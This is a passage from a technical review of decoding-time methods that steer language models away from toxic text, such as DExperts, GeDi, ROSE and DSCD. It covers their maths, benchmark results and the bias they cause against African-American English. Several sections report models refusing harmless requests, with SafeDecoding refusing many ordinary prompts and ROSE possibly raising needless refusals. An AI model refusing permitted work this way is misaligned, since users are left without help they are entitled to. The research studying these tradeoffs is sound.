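| DExperts, *α* = 2 | 0.015% |

Of 100 texts, 50 begin with A and 50 begin with B. Five of the A texts and 45 of the B texts are harmless. Discarding the 50 toxic texts leaves 50, of which five, or 10%, begin with A.

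A program that only bans toxic words does not ban A, so it still starts half of its texts with A and must then force each of them into one of the few harmless continuations. A perfect ban would still keep the text clean, but an imperfect one does badly. Suppose it removes only four fifths of the toxic continuations and the program draws from what remains. After A, 64% of the texts are still toxic, compared with 2% after B. Because half of the texts start with A, a third of all texts are toxic, whereas only 8% would be if A started 10% of them.

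GeDi gets the right answer because its class-conditional model has learned how toxic texts begin. The model gives A a probability of 0.9 under the toxic label and 0.1 under the non-toxic label. Half of all texts here are toxic, so equal priors are correct, and Bayes' rule gives the non-toxic class a probability of 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B. Multiplying these by the base model's 0.5 for each word and rescaling gives A 10% and B 90%. GeDi can look ahead without generating the rest of the text because the next-token probabilities already reflect what usually follows. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) makes this look-ahead explicit with a value function, which estimates from an unfinished text how good the finished text will be on average.

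DExperts uses the same look-ahead but overshoots, because subtracting the anti-expert penalises A a second time for the same risk. Its expert gives A a probability of 0.1 and its anti-expert gives it 0.9, so the multiplier is one ninth for A and 9 for B. The weights are 0.5 / 9 = 0.056 and 0.5 × 9 = 4.5, which leaves A with 1.2%. The expert alone would have given the correct 10%.

More generally, let *q* be the chance that a text stays non-toxic after a given word. Perfect models would give the expert a probability proportional to *Pq* and the anti-expert one proportional to *P*(1 − *q*), where *P* is the base model's probability. The steered weights are then

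$$\text{GeDi: } P\,q^{\omega} \qquad\qquad \text{DExperts: } P\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{\alpha}$$

GeDi at *ω* = 1 multiplies a word's probability by the probability that the text stays harmless, while DExperts at *α* = 1 multiplies it by the odds. The two methods can treat mostly safe words very differently. If two words are equally likely, but one leads to toxic text once in 100 times and the other once in 1,000, GeDi would leave each with about half of their combined probability, just as discarding toxic texts would. DExperts would cut the riskier word's share to 9%, although 99% of its continuations are harmless.

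Real models are far from perfect, so these figures don't predict how either method behaves in use. An anti-expert trained on news comments picks up how toxic comments tend to begin, which may be of little help with the opening of a short story. A higher steering strength can partly make up for such weak signals. With perfect models and no length scaling, GeDi's recommended strength of 30 would overshoot far more than DExperts. But the example shows that raising the strength beyond a certain point changes which harmless texts the model writes, instead of only removing more toxic text.

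### Subtraction as a reward

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning. They reward the model for good text and penalise it for moving too far from its original behaviour. If *r*(*y*) is the reward for a whole text *y*, the goal is to find the distribution *π* that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{P(y)}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far *π* has moved from the base model *P*, and *β* sets the size of the penalty. Now define

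$$\pi^{*}(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,P(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities of all texts sum to 1. Substituting this into the goal turns it into *β* ln *Z* minus *β* times the KL divergence between *π* and *π*\*. The first term is fixed and the divergence is never negative, so the best choice is *π* = *π*\*.

If the reward is the log ratio of expert to anti-expert, ln(*P*<sup>+</sup>(*y*) / *P*<sup>−</sup>(*y*)), and *β* is 1/*α*, the solution becomes

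$$\pi^{*}(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,P(y)\left(\frac{P^{+}(y)}{P^{-}(y)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

This is the DExperts formula applied to whole texts. The steering strength *α* is therefore the inverse of the penalty, so a high *α* corresponds to training a model with a weak penalty for departing from how it originally wrote.

*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) uses the same reasoning to imitate the fine-tuning of a large model. It takes the ratio of a small model's probabilities after fine-tuning to its probabilities before, and applies that ratio to a large base model. For example, when asked where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born, the small fine-tuned model favours places over years but can't pick out the right place. The large model can produce the right city but might answer with a year. The ratio makes places more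 likely relative to years, and the large model's own probabilities favour the right city. This also explains how a small expert and anti-expert can steer a much larger base model, since they only have to provide the reward and can rely on the base model for knowledge.

Subtraction only approximately matches reward-based training when it is applied one token at a time. The exact formula has a single *Z*, which sums over every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10<sup>94</sup> texts of 20 tokens, so nobody can compute *Z*. DExperts and Mitchell and colleagues' method instead rescale the probabilities to sum to 1 after every token.

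This shortcut causes the overshoot in the example with A and B. Suppose that the people who sort the training texts mislabel one in a hundred, which keeps all the ratios finite. The ratio of expert to anti-expert is then 99 for every harmless text, whichever word it begins with. The exact formula at *α* = 1 therefore multiplies the probability of every harmless text by the same factor, and A comes first 10% of the time, as it should. Token by token, a harmless text that begins with A has a ratio of 0.12 at the first word and 818 for the rest, while one that begins with B has ratios of 8.3 and 12. Both pairs multiply to 99. But the program chooses the first word before the later ratios apply, and then it rescales, so the 818 never makes up for the 0.12 and A comes first only 1.4% of the time.

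Searching over longer passages is one way to reduce this error. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (2024) uses the log ratio of two small models' probabilities to compare several candidate passages and continue the best, instead of reweighting each token. A passage with an unpromising start can still be chosen if its later words improve its score, but the program has to generate extra text and discard it.

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) tested the reward interpretation on two models of about 3 billion parameters, comparing each model before and after preference training. Giving the contrast more weight raised the log ratio of the generated text, as the theory predicts. Scores from a separate reward model stayed high as long as the contrast had at least half the weight, and dropped sharply below that. Every run used the plausibility rule, so the test doesn't show whether the same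 holds without it. The test measured general response quality, and toxicity may behave differently.

### One formula for several methods

Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, bring many steering methods under one formula. They look for the distribution that is close to some models and far from others, measured by KL divergence. If model *i* has next-token probabilities *Q<sub>i</sub>* and weight *w<sub>i</sub>*, positive to attract and negative to repel, the answer is

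$$P(v) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i \ln Q_i(v)}{\sum_i w_i}\right)$$

DExperts gives the base model a weight of 1, the expert *α* and the anti-expert −*α*, so the weights sum to 1. If the base model with a toxic prompt is subtracted instead, at a weight of 0.6, the weights sum to 0.4. Dividing both weights by 0.4 gives 2.5 for the base model and −1.5 for the toxic version, which are the weights DExperts uses without an expert at *α* = 1.5. By the same conversion, a weight of 0.96 corresponds to an *α* of 24.

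The weights must have a positive sum. Otherwise the problem becomes getting as far from the models as possible, which has no useful answer. Li and colleagues' method has weights of 1 and −1, which sum to zero, so the formula doesn't cover it. Nothing in their score keeps the output close to the large model's, so the plausibility rule has to.

Dekoninck and colleagues also propose the union operator, which subtracts the larger of a token's log probabilities under the base model and the toxic prompt. If the toxic prompt doesn't raise a token's probability, the base model's value cancels out and the token keeps its weight. Like self-debiasing, the operator lowers only the probabilities that the toxic prompt raises, but because it works with ratios, it can also suppress a rare slur. The table gives the factor by which each method multiplies the base model's probability in the running example,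 before any nucleus cut or rescaling.

| Method | Multiplier | "her" | "xylophone" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeDi, *ω* = 2 | class probability to the power *ω* | 0.06 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, *α* = 2 | (expert / anti-expert) to the power *α* | 0.11 | 100 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only, *α* = 2 | (base / anti-expert) to the power *α* | 0.34 | 100 |
| Self-debiasing, *λ* = 10 | exponential of *λ* times the difference if the prefix raises the token, otherwise 1 | 0.08 | 1 |
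| Union operator, weight 0.96 | (base / toxic prompt) to the power 24 if the prompt raises the token, otherwise 1 | 0.000002 | 1 |

The union operator can run at a strength that would ruin plain subtraction, which would boost "xylophone" by a factor of 10<sup>24</sup>. To test the operator, Dekoninck and colleagues had three models reply to 2,000 toxic messages from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board and scored the replies with Perspective. The table compares three of the methods, with toxicity first and perplexity in brackets.

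| Method | Llama-2-13B | Pythia-12B | MPT-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.288 (13.5) | 0.264 (22.9) | 0.269 (19.8) |
| Self-debiasing, *λ* = 10 | 0.251 (15.5) | 0.230 (27.7) | 0.253 (22.5) |
| Plain subtraction, weight 0.6 | 0.208 (12.7) | 0.183 (32.4) | 0.190 (23.1) |
| Union operator, weight 0.96 | 0.201 (11.1) | 0.170 (22.9) | 0.193 (19.7) |

Dekoninck and colleagues conclude that the union operator clearly beats earlier methods, but they ran self-debiasing only at its mildest setting. The union operator reduced toxicity only slightly more than plain subtraction did, and on MPT-7B it did slightly worse. Its clearer gain is in perplexity, which stayed at or below the unsteered level for all three models, as expected from a method that leaves most words alone. GPT-4, judging toxicity and relevance, preferred the union operator's replies to those from plain subtraction by 40% to 38%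 with Llama-2 and by 41% to 33% with Pythia. Adding a toxicity classifier reduced toxicity scores further, to 0.162 for Llama-2 at the best setting.

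## Does the method carry over to newer models and other harms?

Subtracting an anti-expert's predictions also reduces toxic text on base models of around 7 billion parameters, though rarely by as much as on GPT-2. The gains tend to be smaller on chat models that already refuse most harmful requests, and instructing them to do better sometimes works as well. The method improves some measures of stereotyping and worsens others.

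### Trained anti-experts on larger models

*Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method with DExperts on GPT-2 XL and three newer models, none of the four tuned to follow instructions. The models wrote the usual 25 continuations per prompt, but the prompts were disparaging statements from ToxiGen, and an open classifier, Detoxify, scored the results. The table gives the toxicity probability, with perplexity in brackets. The other method in the table, LM-Steer, changes the base model's word embeddings (the vectors that represent words) and runs no second model.

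| Base model | Unsteered | LM-Steer | DExperts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.54 (17.5) | 0.42 (19.4) | 0.48 (18.1) |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.59 (7.5) | 0.46 (11.6) | 0.45 (10.6) |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.79 (16.7) | 0.75 (22.4) | 0.60 (26.7) |
| Falcon-7B | 0.59 (10.7) | 0.39 (28.5) | 0.29 (28.2) |

DExperts helped on all four models and did better than LM-Steer on OPT and Falcon. But Liu and colleagues had cut GPT-2 Large's toxicity probability from 52% to 13%, a much larger drop than any here. Falcon was the only model whose toxicity probability fell by half, and its perplexity more than doubled. The prompts partly explain the smaller drops, since a text that already disparages someone is harder to continue harmlessly.

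Sun, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Expert-Guided Extinction of Toxic Tokens for Debiased Generation*, dropped the expert. Their method, EXPOSED, trains the smallest model of a family on hate speech and abusive posts and uses it as the anti-expert for a larger one. GPT-2 Small steered GPT-Neo (2.7 billion parameters), FLAN-T5 Small steered FLAN-T5 XL (3 billion), and TinyLlama steered LLaMA-2-7B. The formula resembles that of self-debiasing, with the anti-expert's probability *P*<sup>−</sup> in place of the one under a toxic prefix:

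$$\tilde{P}(w) \propto m(w)\,P(w), \qquad m(w) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d(w) < -\tau \\ e^{-\lambda d(w)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad d(w) = P^{-}(w) - P(w)$$

The margin *τ*, usually 0.05, is meant to catch borderline words, to which the anti-expert doesn't give a clearly higher probability than the base model does. But the published formula raises the weight of any word whose difference lies between −0.05 and 0, because *e* then has a positive exponent. For example, if the base model gives a word a probability of 0.05 and the anti-expert gives it 0.01, the formula multiplies the word's weight by 55 at *λ* = 100, while a word with probabilities of 0.40 and 0.25 keeps its weight. This may help explain why the text deteriorates at high strengths.

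Sun and colleagues tested EXPOSED on 1,199 of the prompts most likely to lead to toxic text. Their GPT-Neo results are hard to trust because the toxicity, threat and perplexity figures for both the unsteered model and self-debiasing match, to the last decimal, those that Schick and colleagues had published for GPT-2 XL. These rows probably come from the earlier paper, so the table leaves GPT-Neo out. It gives the toxicity rate for the other two models, with perplexity in brackets.

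| Method | FLAN-T5 XL | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 65.8% (20.3) | 52.9% (19.4) |
| Self-debiasing | 48.1% (21.3) | 42.5% (22.4) |
| DExperts | 48.9% (25.1) | 41.7% (24.9) |
| EXPOSED, *λ* = 50 | 43.2% (22.0) | 36.8% (21.9) |
| EXPOSED, *λ* = 150 | 35.8% (29.7) | 29.2% (32.8) |
| Moral self-correction | 39.2% (19.9) | 37.7% (19.2) |

EXPOSED did better than both older methods, but its strongest rival, moral self-correction, uses no bad model. It prompts the language model to revise and improve its own answer. Self-correction roughly matched EXPOSED at *λ* = 50 and left perplexity slightly below the unsteered level. Pei and colleagues had found that asking OPT-6.7B for harmless text made its output more toxic, so a request to revise an existing answer may be easier for a model to follow. Self-correction is slower, though, because the model has to write several answers.

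### Stereotypes

An insult is offensive wherever it appears, but a stereotype often depends on how frequently a model associates a group with something. "The woman works as a nurse" is an ordinary sentence, but a model is biased if it describes women as nurses far more often than it does men. Steering therefore has to change a word's probability for one group without suppressing the word in general.

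In *Towards Resource Efficient and Interpretable Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Tong, Zemour and colleagues (2024) used the DExperts formula at *α* = 1 to reduce bias. They trained anti-experts on stereotyped sentences from Reddit and experts on versions with the groups or attributes swapped. About 500 sentences of each kind were enough for gender and for race, and about 950 for religion. Training took five minutes. The quality of the sentences varies, and one of those meant to be unbiased is "the programming lady is probably cute and really nice".

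Small GPT-2 models steered GPT-2 Medium, and Llama 3.2 models with 1 billion parameters steered the 3-billion version. Neither of the steered models was a chat model. Tong and colleagues used several measures of bias:

- The stereotype score is the percentage of StereoSet sentences for which the model prefers the stereotyped word to its opposite.
- The regard gap and the toxicity gap compare how favourably, and how abusively, the model writes about different groups.
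- The Hellinger distance compares the model's next-word probabilities for different groups.

StereoSet also offers a third, unrelated word for each sentence. For "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", the options are "soft", "determined" and "fish". The language score is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a sensible word to the unrelated one. The table shows Llama's results before and after steering. Tong and colleagues multiplied both gaps and the distance by 100.

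| Measure | Ideal | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype score | 50 | 67.3 → 62.4 | 63.9 → 51.4 | 62.8 → 56.1 |
| Regard gap | 0 | 1.56 → 1.07 | 1.57 → 0.84 | 6.38 → 3.15 |
| Toxicity gap | 0 | 0.15 → 0.24 | 0.03 → 0.08 | 4.81 → 6.49 |
| Hellinger distance | 0 | 19.4 → 25.8 | 10.0 → 28.3 | 10.1 → 23.6 |
| Language score | 100 | 94.9 → 92.8 | 92.2 → 88.3 | 92.2 → 84.9 |

Steering reduced all three biases by the first two measures but made them worse by the next two. Each figure comes from a single run, so the tiny toxicity gaps for gender and race may be noise, but the Hellinger distance rose too much to dismiss as noise. It barely changed on GPT-2 Medium. Tong and colleagues consider the stereotype score the more suitable of the two measures, but it is also the one their method improves.

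The language score falls because "fish" gains probability relative to words that make sense, which is a version of the "xylophone" problem. The problem is much worse without a trained expert. When Tong and colleagues replaced the expert with an untrained copy of the same small model, Llama's language score fell to 84 for gender, 74 for race and 76 for religion, and its perplexity rose from 10.4 to 15.6. The full method raised perplexity to only 11.0.

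The program computes the steering signal separately, so researchers can inspect its effect on each word. Given a sentence about a woman who works in a hospital, GPT-2 Small is about ten times as likely to continue with "nurse" as when the sentence is about a man. Steering moved the probabilities in the right direction, but it also made "nurse" less likely overall. Tong and colleagues suspect that the training data caused this. If the anti-expert is trained on sentences in which women work as nurses and the expert on sentences in which women work as doctors, the difference between them penalises the word "nurse" itself. Training the expert on "The man works as a nurse" might avoid this.

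They also compared their method with Trigger, which uses no anti-expert and instead searches for a string of tokens to put before every prompt. On GPT-2 Medium, Trigger cut the regard gap for gender from 1.97 to 0.49, while the expert and anti-expert cut it to 1.47. Trigger's search optimises for this gap, but Trigger also had side effects. The language score fell from 93.6 to 87.0, compared with 92.4 for the other method, and the Hellinger distance rose from 13.5 to 23.0.

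Sun and colleagues tested how GPT-Neo associates gender with occupation. Without steering, the model's use of female pronouns for 60 occupations correlated at 0.92 with the share of women in those jobs. EXPOSED lowered the correlation to 0.28 at *λ* = 50, self-debiasing to 0.34, and DExperts to 0.32, although its anti-expert had learned only toxicity. Moral self-correction gave −0.12, which is slightly anti-stereotypical but the closest to zero.

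### Chat models and reverse prompts

A chat model reads a system prompt, a set of instructions that its developer places before the user's message. Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *ROSE Doesn't Do That*, run a chat model once with a normal system prompt *s*, which asks for safe and helpful answers, and once with a reverse prompt *ŝ*, which asks for the opposite. For a message *x*, they subtract one set of logits from the other:

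$$\tilde{P}(y_t) = \text{softmax}\big(z(s, x, y_{<t}) - \alpha\, z(\hat{s}, x, y_{<t})\big)$$

The program then takes the most probable token. Zhong and colleagues set *α* to 0.5 for written answers and 0.7 for multiple-choice tests. Their published algorithm has no nucleus cut or plausibility rule, so *α* has to stay low. If the anti-expert's column in the running example stands for the reverse prompt, "his" still comes first at 0.5, but "xylophone" overtakes it at 0.7. When Zhong and colleagues raised *α* to 1.1, the model's safety score fell. At that setting, the two weights, 1 and −1.1, add up to a negative number, which Dekoninck and colleagues' formula doesn't allow.

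ROSE helped most on models trained only to follow instructions. It helped less on models also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to teach a chat model which answers people prefer. The table shows accuracy on CValues, a test of safety and responsibility.

| Model | RLHF | Normal | With ROSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | no | 68.8% | 72.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | no | 64.9% | 67.8% |
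| Chinese-Alpaca-7B | no | 80.4% | 84.2% |
| InternLM-chat-7B | yes | 85.3% | 85.9% |
| Qwen-chat-7B | yes | 89.2% | 89.3% |

CValues has 1,712 questions, so Qwen's gain is equivalent to one question. High starting scores explain only part of the pattern, because Chinese-Alpaca started at 80% and gained the most. On SafetyBench, a larger test, InternLM-chat-7B improved by 3.7 points in Chinese but only 0.7 in English. The largest model in the study, InternLM-chat-20B, gained about one point in each language. Zhong and colleagues lacked the computing power to test larger models and name 70 billion parameters as the size to try next.

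One experiment replaced the usual reverse prompt with a nonsensical instruction for Alpaca-7B to be a "polka-dotted, acrobatic, and pineapple-scented juggler". Subtracting the predictions made with this prompt produced 2.9 of the 3.7 points that the full method gained on CValues, and subtracting the predictions made without any system prompt produced 2.6. Most of the gain on that test therefore came from amplifying the normal safety prompt, which requires no bad example. On SafetyBench, however, the juggler prompt didn't help, and subtracting the predictions made without a system prompt lowered the score by three to five points.

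In *PromptCD*, Bi, Ge and colleagues (2026) show why amplification can help. They gave LLaMA-2-7B-chat the false statement that the official language of France is English, told it to rely on the given text, and asked a question whose answer depended on that statement. The logit of "English" rose from 12.2 to 17.1 and that of "French" fell from 19.3 to 17.6, so the model still narrowly chose "French". A shift 8% larger would have put "English" ahead. Their method contrasts a positive prompt with a negative one, and they report gains in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

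Subtraction can also make a chat model refuse too much. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) argues that ROSE makes refusal more likely whatever the user asks, and that no fixed contrast can both reduce needless refusals and keep the model safe. But Zhong and colleagues found that ROSE raised scores on AlpacaEval, a test with ordinary requests, from 37.3% to 43.2% for Alpaca-7B and from 48.2% to 52.8% for Vicuna-7B. Neither model has RLHF training, though, so the result may not hold for models that already refuse readily.

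One solution is to subtract only after harmful content has been found. *CARE* (2025) describes a procedure in which a guard model checks the answer in short pieces. When it finds harmful content, the program deletes that piece and writes it again, this time subtracting the logits of an uncensored copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from those of the ordinary version.

### Bad predictions from the model's own layers

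Besides reverse prompts, *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) names a model's internal representations as a common source of predictions to subtract. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and a program can convert the output of any layer into next-token probabilities. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DSCD*, use this to find bad predictions inside the model itself:

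1. They run the model on a safe and an unsafe answer to the same request. The layer at which its internal states differ most becomes the toxic layer *T*.
2. For each new token, they look for the layer whose probabilities differ most from those of *T*. This is the safety layer *S*.
3. The layer whose probabilities differ most from those of the final layer *E* becomes the hallucination layer *H*.
4. They combine the probabilities of the three layers into a bad distribution, *q<sub>B</sub>* = *q<sub>H</sub>* − *q<sub>S</sub>* + *q<sub>T</sub>*.
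5. Each token that passes Li and colleagues' plausibility rule gets the score ln(*q<sub>E</sub>* / *q<sub>B</sub>*), and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

A faster version skips the first step and always uses the layer that was most often toxic in earlier tests, such as layer 28 of 32 in Llama-2-7B-chat.

Despite its name, the safety layer is just the layer least like the toxic layer, and the method doesn't check that its predictions are safe. The bad distribution can also contain negative values. If *q<sub>H</sub>* is 0.1, *q<sub>S</sub>* is 0.5 and *q<sub>T</sub>* is 0.2, the result is −0.2, which has no logarithm, and Dong and colleagues don't explain what happens then. Still, the method lowered the average probability of toxic tokens by 48.7%, and applying it in reverse raised that probability by 11.2%.

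The main test was SafeEdit, a set of harmful requests written to get past a model's safety training. The table shows the average percentage of answers rated safe, first by a RoBERTa classifier and then by GPT-4o.

| Model | Judge | Unsteered | DSCD | DSCD, fixed toxic layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | RoBERTa | 57.5 | 65.9 | 62.1 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | GPT-4o | 42.9 | 45.7 | 44.5 |
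| Qwen2-7B-instruct | RoBERTa | 42.1 | 57.9 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2-7B-instruct | GPT-4o | 36.7 | 41.6 | 42.0 |

The gains of 8 and 16 points shrink to 3 and 5 when GPT-4o is the judge. Dong and colleagues say that RoBERTa mainly recognises words from its training data and doesn't understand the answer, so the smaller gains are more believable. On DangerousQA, another set of harmful questions, GPT-4o rated 35% of Llama-2-7B-chat's answers safe with DSCD and 40% without it. All the models in the study have about 7 billion parameters.

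SafeDecoding, a competing method that uses an additional model to make refusals more likely, was better than DSCD at stopping attacks. One type of attack on Llama-2-7B-chat succeeded 18% of the time without steering, 10% with DSCD and 4% with SafeDecoding. Two other types succeeded at most 2% of the time even without steering. On the ordinary requests in AlpacaEval, the same measure was 94% without steering, 92% with DSCD and 78% with SafeDecoding. The measure probably counts answers that aren't refusals. If so, SafeDecoding was safer partly because it refused more requests in general, including many harmless ones.

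DSCD's effect on response time is uncertain. With the fixed toxic layer, Qwen2-7B-instruct took 16% longer to answer. For the uncensored version of Llama-2-7B-chat, DSCD was 14% faster than the unsteered model in one measurement and 6% slower in another. The fluency score on SafeEdit fell from 7.3 to 6.9 for Llama-2-7B-chat and from 7.2 to 6.0 for Mistral-7B.

### Cleaning the training data

Shao and colleagues, who had run DExperts only for comparison, use subtraction before training instead of during generation. They rewrite a toxic corpus with the help of an anti-expert and train other models on the result, so those models need no steering when they write. The pipeline works as follows:

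1. They train a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on a collection of hate speech. This is the anti-expert.
2. They prompt a larger model, usually Qwen2.5-3B, to rewrite each hateful text without the toxicity while preserving its meaning.
3. At every token of the rewrite, the program measures how far the two models' predictions differ and lowers the logits of the tokens that the anti-expert favours most.
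4. The program produces several rewrites of each text and keeps the one with the best combination of low toxicity and similar meaning.

The third step, called SoCD (soft contrastive decoding), sets its own strength. If *δ* is the distance between the two sets of predictions and *V* is the size of the vocabulary, the strength *α* and the number of affected tokens *k* are

$$\alpha = \frac{\ln(1+\delta)}{1+\ln(1+\delta)}, \qquad k = \alpha V$$

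with a lower and an upper limit on *k*. When the models agree, *α* is close to zero and the rewrite continues almost undisturbed. At *δ* = 1, *α* is 0.41, and it approaches 1 as the distance grows. The program considers only tokens that are more probable under the anti-expert than under the rewriting model and takes the *k* with the largest log ratio. From each one's logit it subtracts *α* times the absolute value of the anti-expert's logit.

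That last detail is odd because the absolute value of a single logit has no fixed meaning; only the differences between a model's logits matter. A token with a logit of −8 gets the same penalty as one with a logit of 8.

Training on the rewritten corpus reduced toxicity far more than DExperts did. The toxicity probability fell from 0.54 to 0.18 for GPT-2 XL, from 0.59 to 0.16 for LLaMA-2-7B, from 0.79 to 0.16 for OPT-6.7B and from 0.59 to 0.13 for Falcon-7B. It also fell to between 0.15 and 0.19 on statements about disability, which Shao and colleagues had left out of the corpus. The abstract gives GPT-2 XL's improvement as 0.42 to 0.18, but 0.42 is the score of the best rival methods.

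The anti-expert was responsible for much of this. GPT-2 XL's toxicity probability after training was 0.48 when Shao and colleagues rewrote the corpus with the prompt alone, and 0.26 when they added SoCD.

After training, the models wrote less varied text. LLaMA-2-7B's share of distinct trigrams fell from 0.44 to 0.21, and its perplexity rose from 7.5 to 18.4. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, dropped by one to four points across the four models. Shao and colleagues used the cleaned text to further train existing models, which had already been trained on ordinary web data. Although they present their method as removing toxicity at its source, the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a model were trained only on cleaned text from the start.

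The benefit of SoCD also depended on the size of the rewriting model. It made the text worse with Qwen2.5-0.5B but clearly reduced toxicity with the 3-billion-parameter version. With the 7-billion version, it added almost nothing to the effect of the prompt, and the text became slightly worse. Since larger rewriters also produced less toxic text overall, the most capable one probably followed the instruction well enough that the anti-expert had little left to correct.

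## What do toxicity scores miss, and whose language suffers?

A steering method can lower its toxicity score by preventing abuse or by avoiding words that the scoring classifier wrongly associates with abuse. Detoxified models do both, and they become worse at handling African-American English and text that mentions minorities, even when the text is inoffensive. The scores also depend on when researchers ran the test, because Jigsaw retrained its Perspective classifier without notice.

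### The same comments on both sides

Most anti-experts learn from comments rated under much the same scheme as Perspective's own training data. According to *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022), half of the classifier's pretraining text came from a private collection of about 4.6 billion comments and messages, typically from online forums. If such comments or their ratings are biased, the anti-expert and Perspective are likely to share that bias.

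Hartmann and colleagues recount that harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic in Jigsaw's own early tests. Suppose that after "My brother is", the anti-expert gives "gay" a probability of 0.02 and the expert gives it 0.005, because the word appears more often in abusive comments. At *α* = 2, DExperts divides the word's weight by 16. The model then writes fewer harmless sentences about gay brothers. Since Perspective would have flagged some of them, the toxicity score improves, even though those sentences would have insulted nobody.

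Hartmann and colleagues call this circular evaluation and count DExperts among the methods that took their training labels from Perspective. That isn't quite right, since human raters labelled the comments that DExperts uses. In the DExperts experiments, Liu and colleagues used Perspective to select the training text for DAPT, which did much worse than DExperts. A close match between training data and scorer is therefore not enough on its own to produce a good score.

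Perspective also misses abuse. Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that it misses hate that depends on background knowledge, and that it scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text. That is enough for a continuation of 20 tokens, but in a long answer from a chat model, anything after the first paragraph or so would not affect the score.

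A toxicity score measures how confident the classifier is that a text is toxic, so a text that scores 0.7 isn't necessarily more abusive than one that scores 0.5. The average maximum toxicity in the standard test is an average of these confidence scores and therefore doesn't measure how severe the toxicity is.

### African-American English and identity terms

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested how detoxification affects harmless text. They applied four methods to GPT-2 Medium: DAPT, PPLM, GeDi and output filtering, which generates ten continuations and returns the one a classifier scores as least toxic. All four methods used the Jigsaw comments.

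Xu and colleagues then measured perplexity on tweets written by people, which shows how well a detoxified model predicts a given kind of language. Some of the tweets came in pairs with the same content, one in African-American English (AAE), the dialect of many Black Americans, and one in what the researchers call White-aligned English. Another set of 1,000 tweets contained identity terms such as "gay" or "Muslim". They used Perspective to remove toxic tweets from these sets, so any harm they found was to text that Perspective had rated non-toxic.

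Perplexity rose sharply on toxic tweets, as intended, but it also rose unevenly on non-toxic ones. With PPLM, it rose by a factor of 2.1 on non-toxic tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3 on non-toxic tweets with identity terms. Part of the general rise probably comes from training on news comments and testing on tweets, but that doesn't explain why the increase was about twice as large for some tweets as for others.

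GeDi at its recommended strength of 30 gave almost infinite perplexity, so the researchers used 0.3 for the main comparison. Without steering, GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on AAE as on White-aligned English. The ratio grew to almost 400 as the researchers increased the strength. On average, steering therefore reduced a token's probability by a factor about 130 times larger in the AAE tweets than in the other tweets. A few words that GeDi almost rules out can have a large effect on such an average, so the figure doesn't mean that the text GeDi generates is hundreds of times worse in one dialect.

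Xu and colleagues tested generated text by cutting tweets in half and having the models continue 50 in each dialect for 30 tokens. Three crowd workers compared each continuation with one from unsteered GPT-2. The workers found the text from all four methods less toxic than GPT-2's. But more than 80% of them found GeDi's text less relevant to the prompt, and the text from every method except DAPT seemed less fluent.

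All methods did worse still on AAE prompts, in relevance, fluency and style. Relevance fell the most, and raters preferred GeDi's text for relevance only half as often as they did with White-aligned prompts. In one pair of prompts, about confronting a man who disrespects a woman, GeDi continued the White-aligned version with a grammatical but unpleasant remark about what she should wear. It continued the AAE version with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u". Fifty prompts per dialect are too few to measure the gap exactly, but the ratings are consistent with the perplexities.

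Xu and colleagues blame spurious correlations in the training data. Raters who don't know AAE often mistake it for rudeness and label harmless comments in the dialect as toxic. Words for minorities are also more common in toxic comments than elsewhere, because many abusive comments attack those groups. A model trained on such data to recognise toxicity learns to treat both the dialect and these words as signs of it.

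DAPT showed the same bias without any second model, so steering is not the only cause. If the non-toxic set contains little AAE, further training on it makes the base model produce less AAE as well as fewer insults. However, raters found DAPT's text more fluent than that of the other methods.

Xu and colleagues didn't test DExperts. It is trained on the same comments, and its multiplier depends on how the toxic and non-toxic ones differ, so there is good reason to expect some bias, though its size is hard to predict. The expert and the anti-expert process the whole sentence and may treat "gay" differently in a family story and in a quarrel, but the same is true of GeDi's class-conditional model. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that toxicity classifiers overestimate toxicity in text by or about minorities and give this as a reason for their human evaluation, but that evaluation used ordinary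 web prompts and didn't compare dialects.

People who speak African American English (AAE) may have to write differently to get useful answers from a detoxified model, and a model that avoids the name of a group can't discuss that group. Xu and colleagues mention Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that would talk about Christianity but not about Islam. They suggest better annotation, as well as training methods that tolerate biased data, but better annotation costs more and those training methods were still far from reliable.

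### When most flagged text is harmless

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, a study from DeepMind, looked at what happens when toxicity scores become very low. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large web corpus, and compared three ways of making it less toxic, alone and in combination:

- They filtered the training data with Perspective at three thresholds. The strictest kept only 22% of the documents.
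- They filtered the output with a separate classifier trained on Civil Comments, which rejected up to four continuations per prompt.
- They steered the model with PPLM.

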